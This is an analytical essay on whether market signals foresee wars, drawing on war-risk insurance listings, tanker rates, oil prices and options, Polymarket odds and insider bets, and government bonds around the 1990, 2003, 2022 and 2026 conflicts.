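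The Black Sea listing was the committee's best forecast. *London Marine Insurers Add Russian, Ukrainian Waters to High Risk List* (Saul, 2022) reported that the committee had been due to meet in March but called a special meeting. On the same day, Russia said that some of its troops were returning to base, and a source in the Russian insurance market told Interfax that tension was starting to ease. The committee was right to ignore this. Its listing raised premiums before the invasion, and a few airlines in Ukraine were already struggling to insure their flights. But Western governments had been warning of an invasion for weeks, so the listing only confirmed their warnings.

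The Gulf shows the opposite problem: its waters were already listed, so the list could not give a new warning. The Joint War Committee's *JWC Listed Areas* (2023) included Iran, the United Arab Emirates and the waters of the Gulf, and stayed in force until March 2026. Recamara's *London insurance market's war committee reviews security situation in Middle East* reports that the committee met during the fighting in June 2025 and left the list unchanged because ships in most of the Middle East already had to notify their insurers.

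Other warnings in June 2025 came just as late. The Joint Maritime Information Center's *Escalating Regional Tensions* (2025), a notice to merchant ships from a multinational naval centre, rated the threat to shipping "elevated" on 12 June, one day before Israel attacked. It cited stalled nuclear talks and harsher rhetoric, both of which were public.

The Joint War Committee has more reason to list too many areas than too few, because its members may have to pay for a ship lost in an area left off the list, while an unnecessary listing lets them charge more. Pakistan stayed on the list until July 2026, although few people expected a war there to threaten merchant ships. Insurance quotes can also change before the committee acts. S&P Global's *Middle East shipping insurance costs rise on Hormuz risks* (2026) reported that quotes for Hormuz had reached 7.5 to 10 percent by 22 July 2026. A week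 later, the committee extended its zone northwards and added the whole of Saudi Arabia.

### The weeks before the 2026 strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on Saturday 28 February 2026, after weeks of American military build-up and public threats. Shipping prices and movements responded at very different times:

| Series | Before the strikes | After the strikes |
|---|---|---|
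| Supertankers, Gulf to China | $117,360 a day on 13 February, $209,550 on 27 February | A similar index was 2.5 times its 27 February level by 3 March |
| Large product tankers, Saudi Arabia to Rotterdam | $44.72 a tonne on 20 February, $53.54 on 27 February | |
| War-risk premium for the Gulf | 0.15 to 0.25 percent of the ship's value, and falling | About 1 percent on 2 March |
| Ships passing through Hormuz | 135 a day on average in February | 91 on 28 February, then 26, 9 and 7 |

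Supertanker rates moved first, in a rally that began in mid-January, according to Breakwave Advisors' *Breakwave Bi-Weekly Tanker Report* (2026). By 26 February they had nearly quadrupled since the start of the year. Reuters' *Rates for Mideast-Asia Oil Tanker at Highest Since 2020* (2026) attributes the surge to traders booking ships early in case of war, but also to Sinokor, a South Korean company buying up supertankers. Sinokor's purchases had started to push up rates in late 2025.

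Comparing routes is one way to separate the two causes, since fear of a war in the Gulf should raise rates most for ships that load there. According to the Baltic Exchange, which compiles freight rates in London, supertanker earnings between 13 and 27 February rose by 79 percent from the Gulf to China, 68 percent from West Africa to China and 28 percent from the US Gulf Coast to China. The gap between the Gulf and West African routes widened by about $21,000 a day, less than a quarter of the Gulf route's $92,000 rise. Fear of war probably accounts for more than that share, because the same ships can serve both routes, so a rush to book in the Gulf leaves fewer for West Africa and raises rates there too.

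Product tankers, which carry fuels such as diesel, seem a clearer case if only the last week is considered. The rate to Rotterdam rose 20 percent, all of it in that week, as Sheridan reported in *European Oil Prices, Tanker Freight Rates Climb Amid US, Israel Strikes*. But the Daily Cargo News' *Baltic Exchange Weekly Report* (2026) for 13 February records that rates on this route had been falling. A forecaster who compared the rate on 27 February with the rate three weeks earlier would have seen a rise of only a little over a tenth. By contrast, the rate for gas carriers from Saudi Arabia to Japan fell sharply in the last week because a problem at the Ras Tanura terminal had left them short of cargo.

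Iran's own oil shipments may have been the most specific sign. According to tracking data in *Iran Ramps Up Oil Tanker Loading as US Builds Military Force* (Soon and Lee, 2026), Iran's Kharg Island terminal loaded nearly 20.1 million barrels from 15 to 20 February, almost three times as much as on the same dates in January. Oil at sea is harder to bomb than oil in tanks, and it can still be sold if the terminal shuts. The surge began 13 days before the attack, but the news report appeared only three days before it. Iran also rushed oil out before the American strikes of June 2025 and, according to gCaptain, during a tense period in 2024, when Israel and Iran exchanged strikes but did not go on to a longer war.

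Insurance premiums provided no warning. They were drifting down in the last week of February because insurers had more capacity than they could sell, and they rose about fivefold once underwriters returned to work the following Monday. Insurance Day's *Gulf war risk premiums top double-digit millions of dollars per trip* reported quotes of 2.5 to 7.5 percent by 10 March, compared with a typical 5 percent in the tanker war of the 1980s.

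Daily counts in S&P Global's *Hormuz oil flows still at a standstill despite US insurance pledge* (2026) show that traffic through the strait also fell only after the attack. Before the attack, exporters had a reason to send more ships, and Saudi Arabia raised its crude shipments in February to their highest level since April 2023. Even a war does not always reduce traffic. In June 2025 an average of 114 ships a day passed through the strait, and the Joint Maritime Information Center's *JMIC Advisory Note Update 013* (2025) found the numbers consistent through the month, despite 12 days of fighting between Israel and Iran.

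The freight market moved before the strikes, but it mostly followed the news. By the time of the last jump in rates, President Trump had publicly given Iran 10 to 15 days at most to make a deal, and the American force in the region was the largest since 2003. The high rates were evidence that people with money at stake took the threat seriously, which is useful when a government might be bluffing, but they could not show that an attack would happen on 28 February. Two days earlier, with rates above $200,000 a day, American and Iranian negotiators were still holding indirect talks. If those talks had succeeded, rates would presumably have dropped and the spike would have counted as a false alarm.

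Supertanker rates reached similar heights in October 2019, after the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese tanker companies, and in spring 2020, when producers flooded the market with oil just as the pandemic cut demand. Neither spike came before a war, so counting 2026, one of the three did.

### Civilian ships in military use

An army that plans to cross the sea needs more ships than most navies own. China's armed forces have practised landings with civilian car ferries since at least 2020, and some of these ferries have modified ramps that let amphibious vehicles drive straight into the water. China also requires builders of some types of merchant ship to meet military standards.

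Ferries normally sail fixed routes to a timetable, so their absence is easy to notice. Many of the largest cross the Bohai Sea in northern China, over 1,000 km from the Taiwan Strait. If they left these routes and gathered in ports opposite Taiwan, a forecaster with AIS data could see it within a day, and passengers would notice the cancelled sailings.

But the ferries also leave their routes for exercises nearly every summer. Suppose 30 large ferries work in the north, two are usually away for repairs and eight leave for a typical exercise. A forecaster who treats five missing ferries as a warning will raise a false alarm nearly every year. A threshold of 20 would avoid this and still detect an invasion that needed nearly all the ferries. However, it would miss a smaller operation, such as the seizure of an outlying island, and the forecaster would have to raise the threshold whenever the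 exercises grew. On Culver's timetable, China would take over civilian ships months before an invasion, so a forecaster would have time to see whether the ferries returned to their routes.

As part of its preparations in 2022, Russia sent six landing ships to the Black Sea. Three left the Baltic in mid-January, three more joined them from the Northern Fleet, and all six passed through the Turkish straits on 8 and 9 February, about two weeks before the invasion. Warships do not have to broadcast AIS signals, so much of the public evidence came from people who photographed the ships from the shore. Russia said the ships were taking part in exercises.

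The movement was a useful warning because it was slow, expensive and hard to explain as routine. But Russia had also sent landing ships from its northern fleets into the Black Sea in April 2021, during an earlier build-up on Ukraine's border, and no invasion followed that year. In 2022, many observers expected the ships to land troops at Odesa, but they did not.

### When ship data mislead

AIS depends on honest crews and on satellite navigation, and both are least reliable where war is likely. Crews can switch off their transmitters or enter a false identity, and they type in the draught by hand. Most of the tankers that carry Iranian oil try to avoid detection, so analysts have to use satellite images to confirm their cargoes. The surge at Kharg Island was visible partly because analysts had years of practice watching it.

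Armed forces also jam or fake satellite-navigation signals, which can put a ship on a map far from where it is. The Joint Maritime Information Center's *JMIC Advisory Note Update 008* (2025) reported persistently high interference around Hormuz in June 2025. In March 2026 the centre advised crews to check AIS against radar and other sources. S&P Global's count of seven ships on 3 March 2026 may be too low, because it was based on AIS signals and some ships could have crossed with their transmitters off. A sudden fall in signals can mean that ships have stayed away or switched off their transmitters, and forecasters need satellite images to tell which.

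Bad weather and congestion produce similar gaps in peacetime. When a typhoon closes ports in the Taiwan Strait, ferries and cargo ships disappear from their routes for a few days, often in the same months as China's exercises. Ships wait outside a congested port's boundary, and PortWatch does not count their cargo until they come in. *An ocean of data*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), proposes indicators of port congestion that could help forecasters recognise these delays. Unlike a military build-up, a storm also tends to hit neighbouring ports at the same time and pass within a week.

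Sanctions are harder to filter out because they reroute ships for months. Marine Link reported that in early 2026 India bought more oil from the Middle East after cutting its purchases from Russia, and Venezuelan oil moved from the "dark" fleet, which evades sanctions, to ordinary tankers. Both changes increased demand for the ships whose rates were climbing before the war with Iran. Forecasters can allow for this by checking whether extra cargoes on one route match missing cargoes on another. If India's extra purchases from the Gulf roughly equal the Russian oil it stopped buying, the switch could explain that part of the rise in Gulf exports without an approaching war.

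## Oil prices, options and betting markets

Freight rates and insurance premiums reflect the danger to ships on particular routes. The price of crude oil reflects a wider danger, because a war in the Gulf can cut supplies to buyers everywhere. The price is public and changes by the minute, and a short formula can convert it into a probability of war if several assumptions hold.

### From a price to a probability

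Suppose a barrel of oil will cost P if peace holds and W if war breaks out, and the chance of war is p. Traders who care only about their average profit will bid today's price, F, to the average of the two outcomes:

F = p × W + (1 − p) × P

Rearranging gives the implied chance of war:

p = (F − P) / (W − P)

If oil would cost $60 in peace and $100 in war, and it trades at $70, the implied chance of war is 10 / 40, or 25 percent. The extra $10 is the war-risk premium. If war breaks out, the price jumps by the remaining $30. The ratio of the premium to the jump gives the odds that traders had put on war, here one to three. When a small premium precedes a large jump, either the war or its severity surprised traders.

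The formula assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning that a dollar is worth the same to them in war as in peace. But war raises an airline's fuel bill and reduces its passenger numbers, so the airline will overpay for oil contracts that protect it. If buyers value a dollar 1.5 times as much in wartime, a price that implies a 25 percent chance of war corresponds to a true chance of about 18 percent.

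The forecaster also needs to know the war price, although nobody knows in advance how much oil a war will stop. The method also requires that nothing else is moving the price, because the forecaster could mistake the effect of a cold winter or an oil workers' strike for fear of war. Russia's gas squeeze on Europe in 2021 was hard to interpret for the same reason.

### Brent before the strikes on Iran

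Brent crude, the international benchmark, closed at $72.87 a barrel on 27 February 2026, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Newsday (2026) called this a seven-month high. A week earlier, Bloomberg's *Oil Traders Rush to Hedge Iran Risk After Wild Start to Year* (2026) reported that some analysts put the risk premium at up to $10. The table compares risk premiums of $10 and a cautious $4, and war prices of $85 and $105.

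| War-risk premium | Peace price | Implied chance if the war price is $85 | Implied chance if the war price is $105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $68.87 | 25 percent | 11 percent |
| $10 | $62.87 | 45 percent | 24 percent |

The same closing price is consistent with a war being anywhere from unlikely to nearly as likely as not. Brent had risen about 18 percent from roughly $61 at the end of 2025. A forecaster who assumed Brent would cost $61 without a war would have calculated a 27 to 49 percent chance of war, but Bloomberg attributed part of the rise to other supply shocks and sanctions.

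Oil prices also depend on the kind of war that traders expect, so the price alone cannot show how likely each kind is. Suppose a limited strike would add $10 to the price and a long war would add $40. A premium of $8 then fits an 80 percent chance of the limited strike and no chance of the long war, a 20 percent chance of the long war and no chance of the limited strike, or a 40 percent chance of the limited strike and a 10 percent chance of the long war.

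This problem arose in February 2026. Before the war, the consultancy Rystad Energy thought limited strikes would add $5 to $10 a barrel through fear alone, while an analyst at CSIS thought a wider war that disrupted tankers could push oil past $90. Newsday reported that analysts saw no incentive for Iran to close the Strait of Hormuz, since that would block its own exports and hurt China, its main customer. Brent passed $105 after the war began, according to *What futures and options say about the cost of war*. Using $105 in the formula gives only an 11 to 24 percent chance of an attack, but traders who expected the strait to stay open would have had a much lower war price in mind. If so, they thought an attack was more likely than that and were mainly wrong about its consequences.

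### Oil in the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991

In June 1990, oil for immediate delivery averaged about $17 a barrel. By the end of July, just before Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August, it cost nearly $21. Iraq was threatening Kuwait, but oil exporters were also negotiating supply cuts, which Iraq wanted. Traders therefore had a reason to pay more even if they expected no invasion. Four days after the invasion the price was about $28, so most of the rise came too late to be a warning.

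The months that followed are a better test, because people knew that an American-led war to expel Iraq was possible. Oil & Gas Journal's *Analysts' Crisis Scenarios Gauge Oil Price Directions* (1990) reported that analysts generally expected oil to cost about $20 a barrel if Iraq withdrew. In the journal's *OGJ Newsletter*, one expert's war scenarios ranged from $30 to $50. Oil peaked at about $40 in mid-October. At that price, the formula gives a 67 percent chance of war if the peace price is $20 and the war price is $50. If the war price is $30, it gives an impossible 200 percent.

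The price then fell through the rest of 1990, even though the United Nations Security Council voted in late November to authorise force after 15 January. A forecaster using the formula would therefore have estimated a falling chance of war as the war approached. Soon after the bombing began in mid-January, oil dropped to about $20, the price analysts had predicted for a peaceful withdrawal.

The formula failed because traders feared losing Saudi oil more than they feared war itself. Iraqi and Kuwaiti exports had largely stopped in August, so a war to free Kuwait could remove little more oil unless it spread to Saudi Arabia. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Price Hikes, Fears of Oil Supply Crisis Trail Iraq Attack on Kuwait*, fear for Saudi supplies raised prices by up to $8 in five days, and the announcement that American troops were going to Saudi Arabia lowered them by about $2. Prices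 fell on that news even though a military build-up is usually a sign of war.

### How options show a range of outcomes

Options let a forecaster avoid guessing a single war price. A call option is the right to buy oil at a fixed price, called the strike, until a set date. Suppose a trader buys a call with a strike of $100 and sells one with a strike of $101, both with the same end date. The pair pays $1 if oil is above $101 on that date and nothing if it is below $100. If the pair costs 12 cents, the implied chance that oil ends above about $100 is 12 percent, ignoring interest and again treating traders as risk-neutral.

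Repeating this at other strikes gives the whole range of expected prices. The numbers below are invented.

| Oil price level | Cost of a pair that pays $1 above that level | Implied chance of ending between this level and the next |
|---|---|---|
| $70 | 45 cents | 25 percent |
| $80 | 20 cents | 4 percent |
| $90 | 16 cents | 4 percent |
| $100 | 12 cents | 8 percent |
| $110 | 4 cents | 4 percent (anywhere above $110) |

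The remaining 55 percent is the chance that oil ends below $70. Oil is twice as likely to end between $100 and $110 as between $90 and $100, which suggests traders are worried about a particular event, such as the closure of a strait, that would send the price far above its usual range.

With strikes very close together, the calculation becomes a formula:

f(K) = e^(rT) × ∂²C/∂K²

Here f(K) is the probability density at price K, C is the price of a call option with strike K, r is the interest rate and T is the time until the option expires. Options trade at only some strikes, so analysts first fit a smooth curve through the available prices. DeSimone and Shih, who work with the data company OptionMetrics, did this for Brent in April 2026.

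The Gulf crisis led two economists at the US Federal Reserve to develop a method for estimating the distribution of future oil prices from option prices (Melick and Thomas, 1997, *Recovering an Asset's Implied PDF from Option Prices*). The holder of an American-style oil option can use it on any day before it expires, so its price has no exact formula in terms of the distribution of oil prices at expiry. Melick and Thomas worked out tight upper and lower limits for the option's price, then looked for the distribution that best fitted the prices traders had paid.

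Melick and Thomas found a distribution for crude oil prices that differed significantly from the results of standard techniques, which assume a single peak. If traders expect oil at either $20 or $50, a single peak puts much of the probability around $35, where few of them expect it to end up. Melick and Thomas combined three curves, so their distribution could have several peaks. The first version of their work, *War and Peace* (1992), stresses that the method does not require prices to follow any standard random process.

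Even a perfect estimate of the oil price distribution from options would not give the probability of war. In January 1991, oil prices fell when war began, so a forecaster who had treated the chance of very expensive oil as the chance of war would have misread the options.

Options can also react too late. On 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked Iran, traders rushed to buy options that would pay off if oil rose sharply. OptionMetrics calculated that these options were at a near-record premium to ordinary ones. Brent had risen about 4 percent on 11 June, when the United States announced that it was moving some staff out of the region, and it rose about 7 percent on the day of the attack. By 24 June, after a ceasefire, it was below its price on the eve of the war. The oil market therefore gave at most two days' warning, and only after a public announcement.

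### A betting contract on Saddam Hussein

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2003) took the chance of war from a betting market and used it to work out oil prices with and without a war. Their paper, *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?*, used contracts on TradeSports, an Irish website, that paid $10 if Saddam Hussein no longer led Iraq by a given date. A price of $7.50 implied a 75 percent chance that he would be gone by then.

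"What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?" compared the prices of betting contracts on Saddam Hussein's removal with oil prices from September 2002 to early February 2003. On average, when the chance of his removal rose by ten percentage points, oil rose by about $1 a barrel and American shares fell by about 1.5 percent. Going from certain peace to certain war would therefore add about $10 to the price of oil. With oil at $35 and the chance at 75 percent, this implied a price of $27.50 if there was peace and $37.50 if there was war.

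Political turmoil in Venezuela was also cutting oil supplies that winter. To allow for it, Leigh and colleagues used the yield on bonds issued by Venezuela's state oil company, which rose when investors worried about the company. Forecasters can use the same approach whenever two crises affect oil at once and some other price responds to only one of them.

By mid-March, when war was nearly certain, oil had reached about $37, close to the estimated war price. It then fell below $30 as the invasion began. Amihud and Wohl, in *Political news and stock prices*, found that during the war oil prices were lower when Saddam's fall was more likely, because his fall would mean a quicker end to the fighting. This reversed the prewar relationship, so forecasts based on the earlier $10 estimate would have been badly wrong.

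The payout also depended on the contract's wording. The invasion began on 20 March, but Baghdad did not fall until 9 April. A contract on Saddam's removal by the end of March therefore paid nothing, although a bet that war would begin by then would have won.

### Betting markets before the strikes on Iran

Polymarket, a website where people bet with cryptocurrency, now offers contracts on many international crises. A contract pays $1 if the event happens by its deadline, so a price of 20 cents implies a 20 percent chance. In 2026 the site offered contracts with 63 deadlines for an American strike on Iran. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) collects their prices from the public record of trades, and *Polymarket traders put chance of US strike on Iran in 24 hours* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) adds a price for 23 February.

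| Date of price | Strike by | Implied chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January | 31 January | 78 percent | No |
| 30 January | 28 February | about 60 percent | Yes |
| 21 February | 28 February | 20 percent | Yes |
| 21 February | 31 March | 63 percent | Yes |
| 21 February | 31 December | 75 percent | Yes |
| 23 February | 27 February | 13 percent | No |
| 27 February | 28 February | 7 percent | Yes |

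Traders were right that a strike was likely in 2026 but wrong about the date. In January they expected it too soon, and on the eve of the attack they gave it a 7 percent chance of happening by the next day. A week before the attack, only eight of the 18 open contracts that later paid out were priced above 50 percent.

Combining these odds with the oil price, as Leigh and colleagues did for Iraq, gives an estimate of the price oil traders expected after a strike. On 20 February Brent was just over $72, and the next day Polymarket traders gave a strike by the end of March a 63 percent chance. If $10 of the oil price was a war-risk premium, the full effect of a strike was 10 / 0.63, or about $16. Adding that to the price without the premium, about $62, gives a war price of about $78. With a $4 premium, the war price was only about $74. Both estimates fit the forecasts for limited strikes and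 are far below $105. The calculation is only suggestive, because the people who bet on Polymarket don't set the price of oil, but it supports the idea that oil traders expected an attack and underestimated the damage.

Prices were also low before the American strike on Iran on 21 June 2025. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) shows that in the hours before the bombing, traders could buy contracts on a strike by 21, 22 or 23 June for 35 cents or less, even though Israel and Iran had already been at war for eight days.

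### The record over many events

Because a few famous crises cannot show how reliable these prices are, Fan and colleagues identified 208 unscheduled international events, including military strikes, ceasefires, sanctions and diplomatic meetings, and found when the first public report of each appeared. They counted an event as predicted if its most heavily traded contract was priced at 50 percent or more.

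Among events whose contracts were open at the time, traders had predicted 43 percent seven days before the first report, 56 percent one day before and 78 percent one minute before. For comparison, Fan and colleagues used 51 central-bank interest-rate decisions, whose dates were public, and traders predicted all of them. Traders did not predict events earlier when trading was heavier.

These figures cover only events that happened, so they leave out false alarms. To count false alarms, Fan and colleagues combined all the deadlines for each question into a daily estimate of the chance that the event would happen within a week. An event followed within a week for 494 of the 12,573 estimates, or 3.9 percent. When they set the threshold low enough to catch half of these cases, 26.5 percent of the warnings were correct, or nearly three false alarms for each correct warning. That is much better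 than the 4 percent for Marwala's network, but the events include talks and sanctions as well as attacks, and websites offer contracts mostly on crises already in the news.

Most readers look at one contract rather than the whole set. Fan and colleagues tested the contract with the first deadline at least seven days away, using 50 percent as the warning threshold. It caught 43.5 percent of the cases, and 24.1 percent of its warnings were correct. Taking its price as the chance of an event within a week gave a Brier score of 0.062, worse than the 0.039 from forecasting zero every day. The combined estimate scored 0.033, slightly better than forecasting zero.

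Polymarket says its prices were on the correct side of 50 percent in 90.4 percent of cases a month before the result. But 74 percent of its yes-or-no questions end in "no", so someone who always bet on "no" would also be right most of the time.

Calibration is a stricter test, which forecasts pass if the events they put at 70 percent happen 70 percent of the time. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le 2026) found that prices on political questions tend to be too close to 50 percent, both on Polymarket and on its rival Kalshi. Events priced above 50 percent therefore happen more often than the price implies, and those priced below it happen less often. Moving prices away from 50 percent would correct this on average, but it would have made the worst Iran forecasts worse, by raising January's 78 percent and lowering the 7 percent on the eve of the attack.

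### Trading on inside information

Soldiers and officials who know about a planned attack can bet on it. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that six newly created accounts made about $1.2 million by betting on the 28 February strike in the hours before it. The legal scholar Rose argues in *Did Insiders Bet on War with Iran?* (2026) that betting markets are useful because insiders know what is about to happen and have a reason to reveal it.

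Prosecutors have begun to bring cases over bets based on classified information. In February 2026, Israel indicted a military reservist and a civilian over bets on Polymarket (Michigan Public, 2026). Washington Examiner's *Two Israelis become first people to be charged over using state secrets* links the case to an account that made $152,000 on four bets about the June 2025 war, three of them on when it would start. In the United States, the Justice Department has accused a soldier of making over $400,000 from bets on the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (*U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information*). Jury selection for his trial began on 7 December 2026 (ABC News, *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets*, 2026).

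The Anti-Corruption Data Collective examined Polymarket bets of at least $2,500 on outcomes priced at 35 percent or less. Across all questions, 14 percent of these bets won, compared with 52 percent on military questions, which is far more than the prices implied. In the June 2025 case, eight accounts made $1.8 million from such bets, most of which they placed in the hours before the strike. Four of the accounts kept almost all their contracts until the end instead of selling as the price rose.

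This is good evidence that somebody had inside information, but the 52 percent probably overstates how common insider trading is. A single attack can settle many contracts, as the strike on Iran settled 18, so a few correct guesses can produce many wins. The Collective notes that luck and mispricing can also produce them.

Insider trading does not necessarily help a forecaster. An insider can buy cheaply only while the price is low, so large profits in the last hours before an event show that the public price had not yet risen enough to warn of it. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) proposes a score for how much information leaks into prices before the news. Fan and colleagues tested whether watching particular accounts would have improved forecasts. Prices alone predicted whether an event would happen within three days with an AUC of 0.935. Adding recent purchases by new, large and previously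 successful accounts lowered the AUC to 0.923. Some accounts seemed to have real skill at timing, but following them gave no earlier warning.

### When prices rose and no war followed

Oil prices have reacted to several Gulf crises that did not lead to war. In September 1996, hostility between the United States and Iraq helped push crude to its highest price since the Gulf War, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *OGJ Newsletter* (1996). Tight supplies explained part of the rise, and the two countries did not go to war until 2003.

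In September 2019, drones and missiles hit the Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq and stopped about half of Saudi production. The United States blamed Iran. According to Universal Asset Owners' *The Probability Desk* (2026), Brent rose about 15 percent in one session and lost the gain within weeks. The higher price reflected lost oil as well as fear. In January 2020, an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Brent briefly passed $70, but within about a week it had fallen below its price before the strike.

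On Polymarket, false alarms were common even before events that eventually happened. Fan and colleagues examined 180 contracts that expired without paying out in the 90 days before such an event, and found that 35 had closed at 50 percent or more on at least one day. The contract for a strike on Iran by the end of January 2026 was one of several warnings that were right about the event but wrong about the date. Whether that counts as a false alarm depends on what the forecaster needed to know. An oil importer choosing a supplier for the year could have used the warning, but an airline relying on it to decide whether to fly over Iran that week would have cancelled flights unnecessarily.

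### Predicting the news or repeating it

A market predicts a war if its prices move before the public has the information. Otherwise its prices only summarize public information, which is useful but gives no extra lead time. Polymarket's prices suggest that its traders relied mostly on public information. One day before the first report of an event, the median price was 97 percent for talks, meetings and calls, which governments often announce, but only 32 percent for military strikes, which they try to hide.

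Traders also tend to start betting after a story is in the news. The most heavily traded contracts for 76 of the 208 events opened less than a week before the event. Polymarket users bet $425.4 million on geopolitical questions in the week that ended the day after the attack on Iran, up from $163.9 million the week before, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Geopolitics Wagers Reach Record as Iran War Escalates* (2026).

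The same was true in 2003. Rigobon and Sack found in *The Effects of War Risk on US Financial Markets* that war risk explained a considerable part of the movement in nine American financial series during the ten weeks before the invasion, when the possibility of war was already in the news every day. Leigh and colleagues could also compare the Saddam contracts with the estimates of William Saletan, a journalist at the online magazine Slate, who published his own estimate of the chance of an invasion each weekday. He read four newspapers and the news wires, and did not look at oil or share prices.

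His estimates had a correlation of 0.88 with the price of the June contract and were consistently higher. Since the invasion happened, he came closer to the outcome than the traders did. One war is not enough to show that he was the better forecaster, and he was estimating the chance of an invasion, while the contract was on Saddam's removal by June. But the comparison makes it hard to argue that the traders had information that a careful newspaper reader lacked.

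## Government bonds and share prices

Researchers can compare government bond prices with far more wars than they can betting odds or oil prices. Most governments borrow by selling bonds, investors trade them every working day, and some price records go back to the early nineteenth century. Betting sites mostly offer contracts on crises already in the news, and oil prices respond mainly to wars that threaten oil supplies.

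A bond is a promise to pay fixed sums on fixed dates. An investor who pays $95 for a promise of $100 in a year earns a return, called the yield, of about 5 percent. If the price falls to $90, a new buyer's yield rises to about 11 percent. Prices and yields therefore move in opposite directions. Researchers often use the spread, the gap between a country's yield and that of a safe borrower such as the United States.

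### Why bonds should fall as war nears

War can hurt bondholders through default, inflation or defeat. It raises military spending and damages the economy that the government taxes, so the government may stop paying its debts. *Disaster Risk through Investors' Eyes* (Margalef, 2024) uses a historical count of 45 government defaults resulting from 95 wars between states.

A government can also pay for a war by printing money, which reduces what a bond's fixed payments will buy. According to Columbia Business School, American and British government bonds lost about 14 percent of their real value on average over the first four years of a war, in records that start in the early eighteenth century. This inflation affects only bonds that a government pays in its own currency, and many poorer countries borrow in dollars or euros, which they cannot print.

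Countries that lose wars have devalued their debts more than the winners have, and new rulers may refuse to pay at all. Russia's Bolshevik government cancelled the Tsar's debts in 1918. Germany's hyperinflation of 1923 made its older bonds worthless, although a later law restored part of their value.

Fear of war can also raise the price of some bonds, because investors looking for safety often buy the bonds of a rich country far from the fighting. A forecaster should therefore expect prices to fall only for the bonds of countries that the war would damage.

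Bonds could in theory give much earlier warning than ship insurance, which reflects the danger over the coming week at most. The buyer of a ten-year bond could lose money if war breaks out at any time in the next ten years, so the price should fall as soon as investors think war is likely in that period, even if they don't know when.

### From a bond price to a chance of war

Margalef's method applies the same logic as the two-outcome formula for oil. He estimates what a bond would cost if investors saw no danger of a disaster, compares that with the actual price, and converts the gap into a probability. For a bond that pays out in one year, the calculation is:

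Chance of war = (1 − actual price / modelled price) / L

L is the share of its value that the bond would lose if war were certain. Margalef assumes that half of governments at war default and that their bondholders then lose 56 percent of their money, an average loss of 28 percent. Two percent inflation reduces the remaining 0.72 of the bond's value to 0.72 / 1.02. War also makes people slightly poorer, and in the model poorer people value their savings more, which raises the bond's price by a factor of 1.084. The bond therefore keeps 0.72 × 1.084 / 1.02, or about 76.5 percent, of its value, and L is 0.235.

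Suppose the modelled price is $95 and the actual price is $90. The gap is 5.3 percent, and 0.053 / 0.235 gives a 22 percent chance of war. This answer depends heavily on the assumed risk of default:

| Chance of default if war comes | Value the bond would lose if war were certain | Implied chance of war at $90 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 9 percent | 61 percent |
| 50 percent (Margalef's assumption) | 23 percent | 22 percent |
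| 100 percent | 53 percent | 10 percent |

The modelled price is another weak point. Margalef calculates it from each country's recent consumption growth and inflation, using data on about 50 countries from 2000 to 2023. If the model were perfect, a 1 percent rise in the modelled price would go with a 1 percent rise in the actual price. In his data, it goes with a rise of only about 0.1 percent.

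He therefore also removes whatever is normal for that country, for bonds of that length and for that quarter. He assumes that anything left over, specific to one country at one time, is fear of a disaster, but it could also reflect many other things, such as a banking crisis or a change in tax policy.

Even if the remainder reflects fear, the model can't separate fear of war from fear of default, because both lower the price. The researcher has to choose which one to look for. Margalef used a 10 percent shortfall as a reference line for a group of countries. Ukraine crossed it when the war began, but Spain, Italy, Greece, Ireland and Portugal all crossed it during the euro debt crisis, when nobody expected them to go to war. Under his assumptions for war, a shortfall of that size on a one-year bond would imply a 40 percent chance of war.

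In principle, a forecaster could also estimate when a war would start by comparing bonds of different maturities. If investors feared a war in about four years, five-year bonds would fall in price and one-year bonds would not. Margalef's model cannot detect this, because it assumes that the chance of a disaster halves with each later year.

### Before the invasion of Ukraine

Margalef estimated the daily chance of an interstate war in Ukraine from December 2021 to March 2022. It was very low two months before the invasion and rose a little in the last six weeks. It was still fairly low after Russia began military exercises in Belarus on 10 February and recognised two breakaway regions of Ukraine on 21 February, and jumped only after the invasion began on 24 February. Rexer, Kapstein and Rivera (2023) report in *Pricing Conflict Risk* that Ukraine's bonds had fallen to 22 cents on the dollar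 within a month of the invasion.

A later version of Margalef's work credits investors with more foresight. Margalef España's doctoral thesis, *3 Essays in Disaster Risk, Conflict, and Tax Evasion* (2025), covers about 60 countries and interprets rising probabilities before the invasion as a sign of anticipation. The estimates for Greece and Ghana reached 100 percent months before those countries restructured their debts. For other events, he found small rises some weeks ahead and a spike shortly before the event or on the day.

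In the thesis's test of how well the probabilities forecast disasters in general, they had an AUC of 0.79 and an average precision, across all warning thresholds, of 0.24. Credit ratings alone did much better, with an AUC of 0.94 and an average precision of 0.76. Adding the bond estimates raised these to 0.97 and 0.92. Because the test counts defaults as well as wars, and credit ratings are meant to predict defaults, it is better evidence that bond prices help to forecast defaults than that they help to forecast wars.

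Russian shares fell much earlier. The Moscow stock exchange's main index peaked at about 4,290 in October 2021. It lost over a tenth of its value on 21 February, closed at about 3,085 on the 22nd, and ended the day of the invasion at 2,058. If fear of war caused the whole fall before the invasion, the two-outcome formula gives (4,290 − 3,085) / (4,290 − 2,058), or a 54 percent chance of war.

That estimate is probably too high, because Russia's central bank raised interest rates from 7.5 to 9.5 percent between October and February, and shares were also falling in other countries. If these two factors alone would have lowered the index to 3,700, the implied chance was 37 percent.

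Either figure would have been a serious warning, far above the base rate for almost any pair of countries. But Western governments were already predicting an invasion, so the index was useful mainly as evidence that investors in Moscow did not dismiss those predictions. The one-day loss of a third also shows that many of them had expected either no attack or a much smaller one.

### Two hundred years of surprises

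In *Market anticipations of conflict onsets*, Chadefaux (2017) examined government bond yields around all conflicts between and within states from 1816 to 2007. He found that investors tended to underestimate the risk before a war began and reacted with surprise immediately afterwards. Their predictions did not improve over the two centuries, and wars that involved democracies caused larger shocks.

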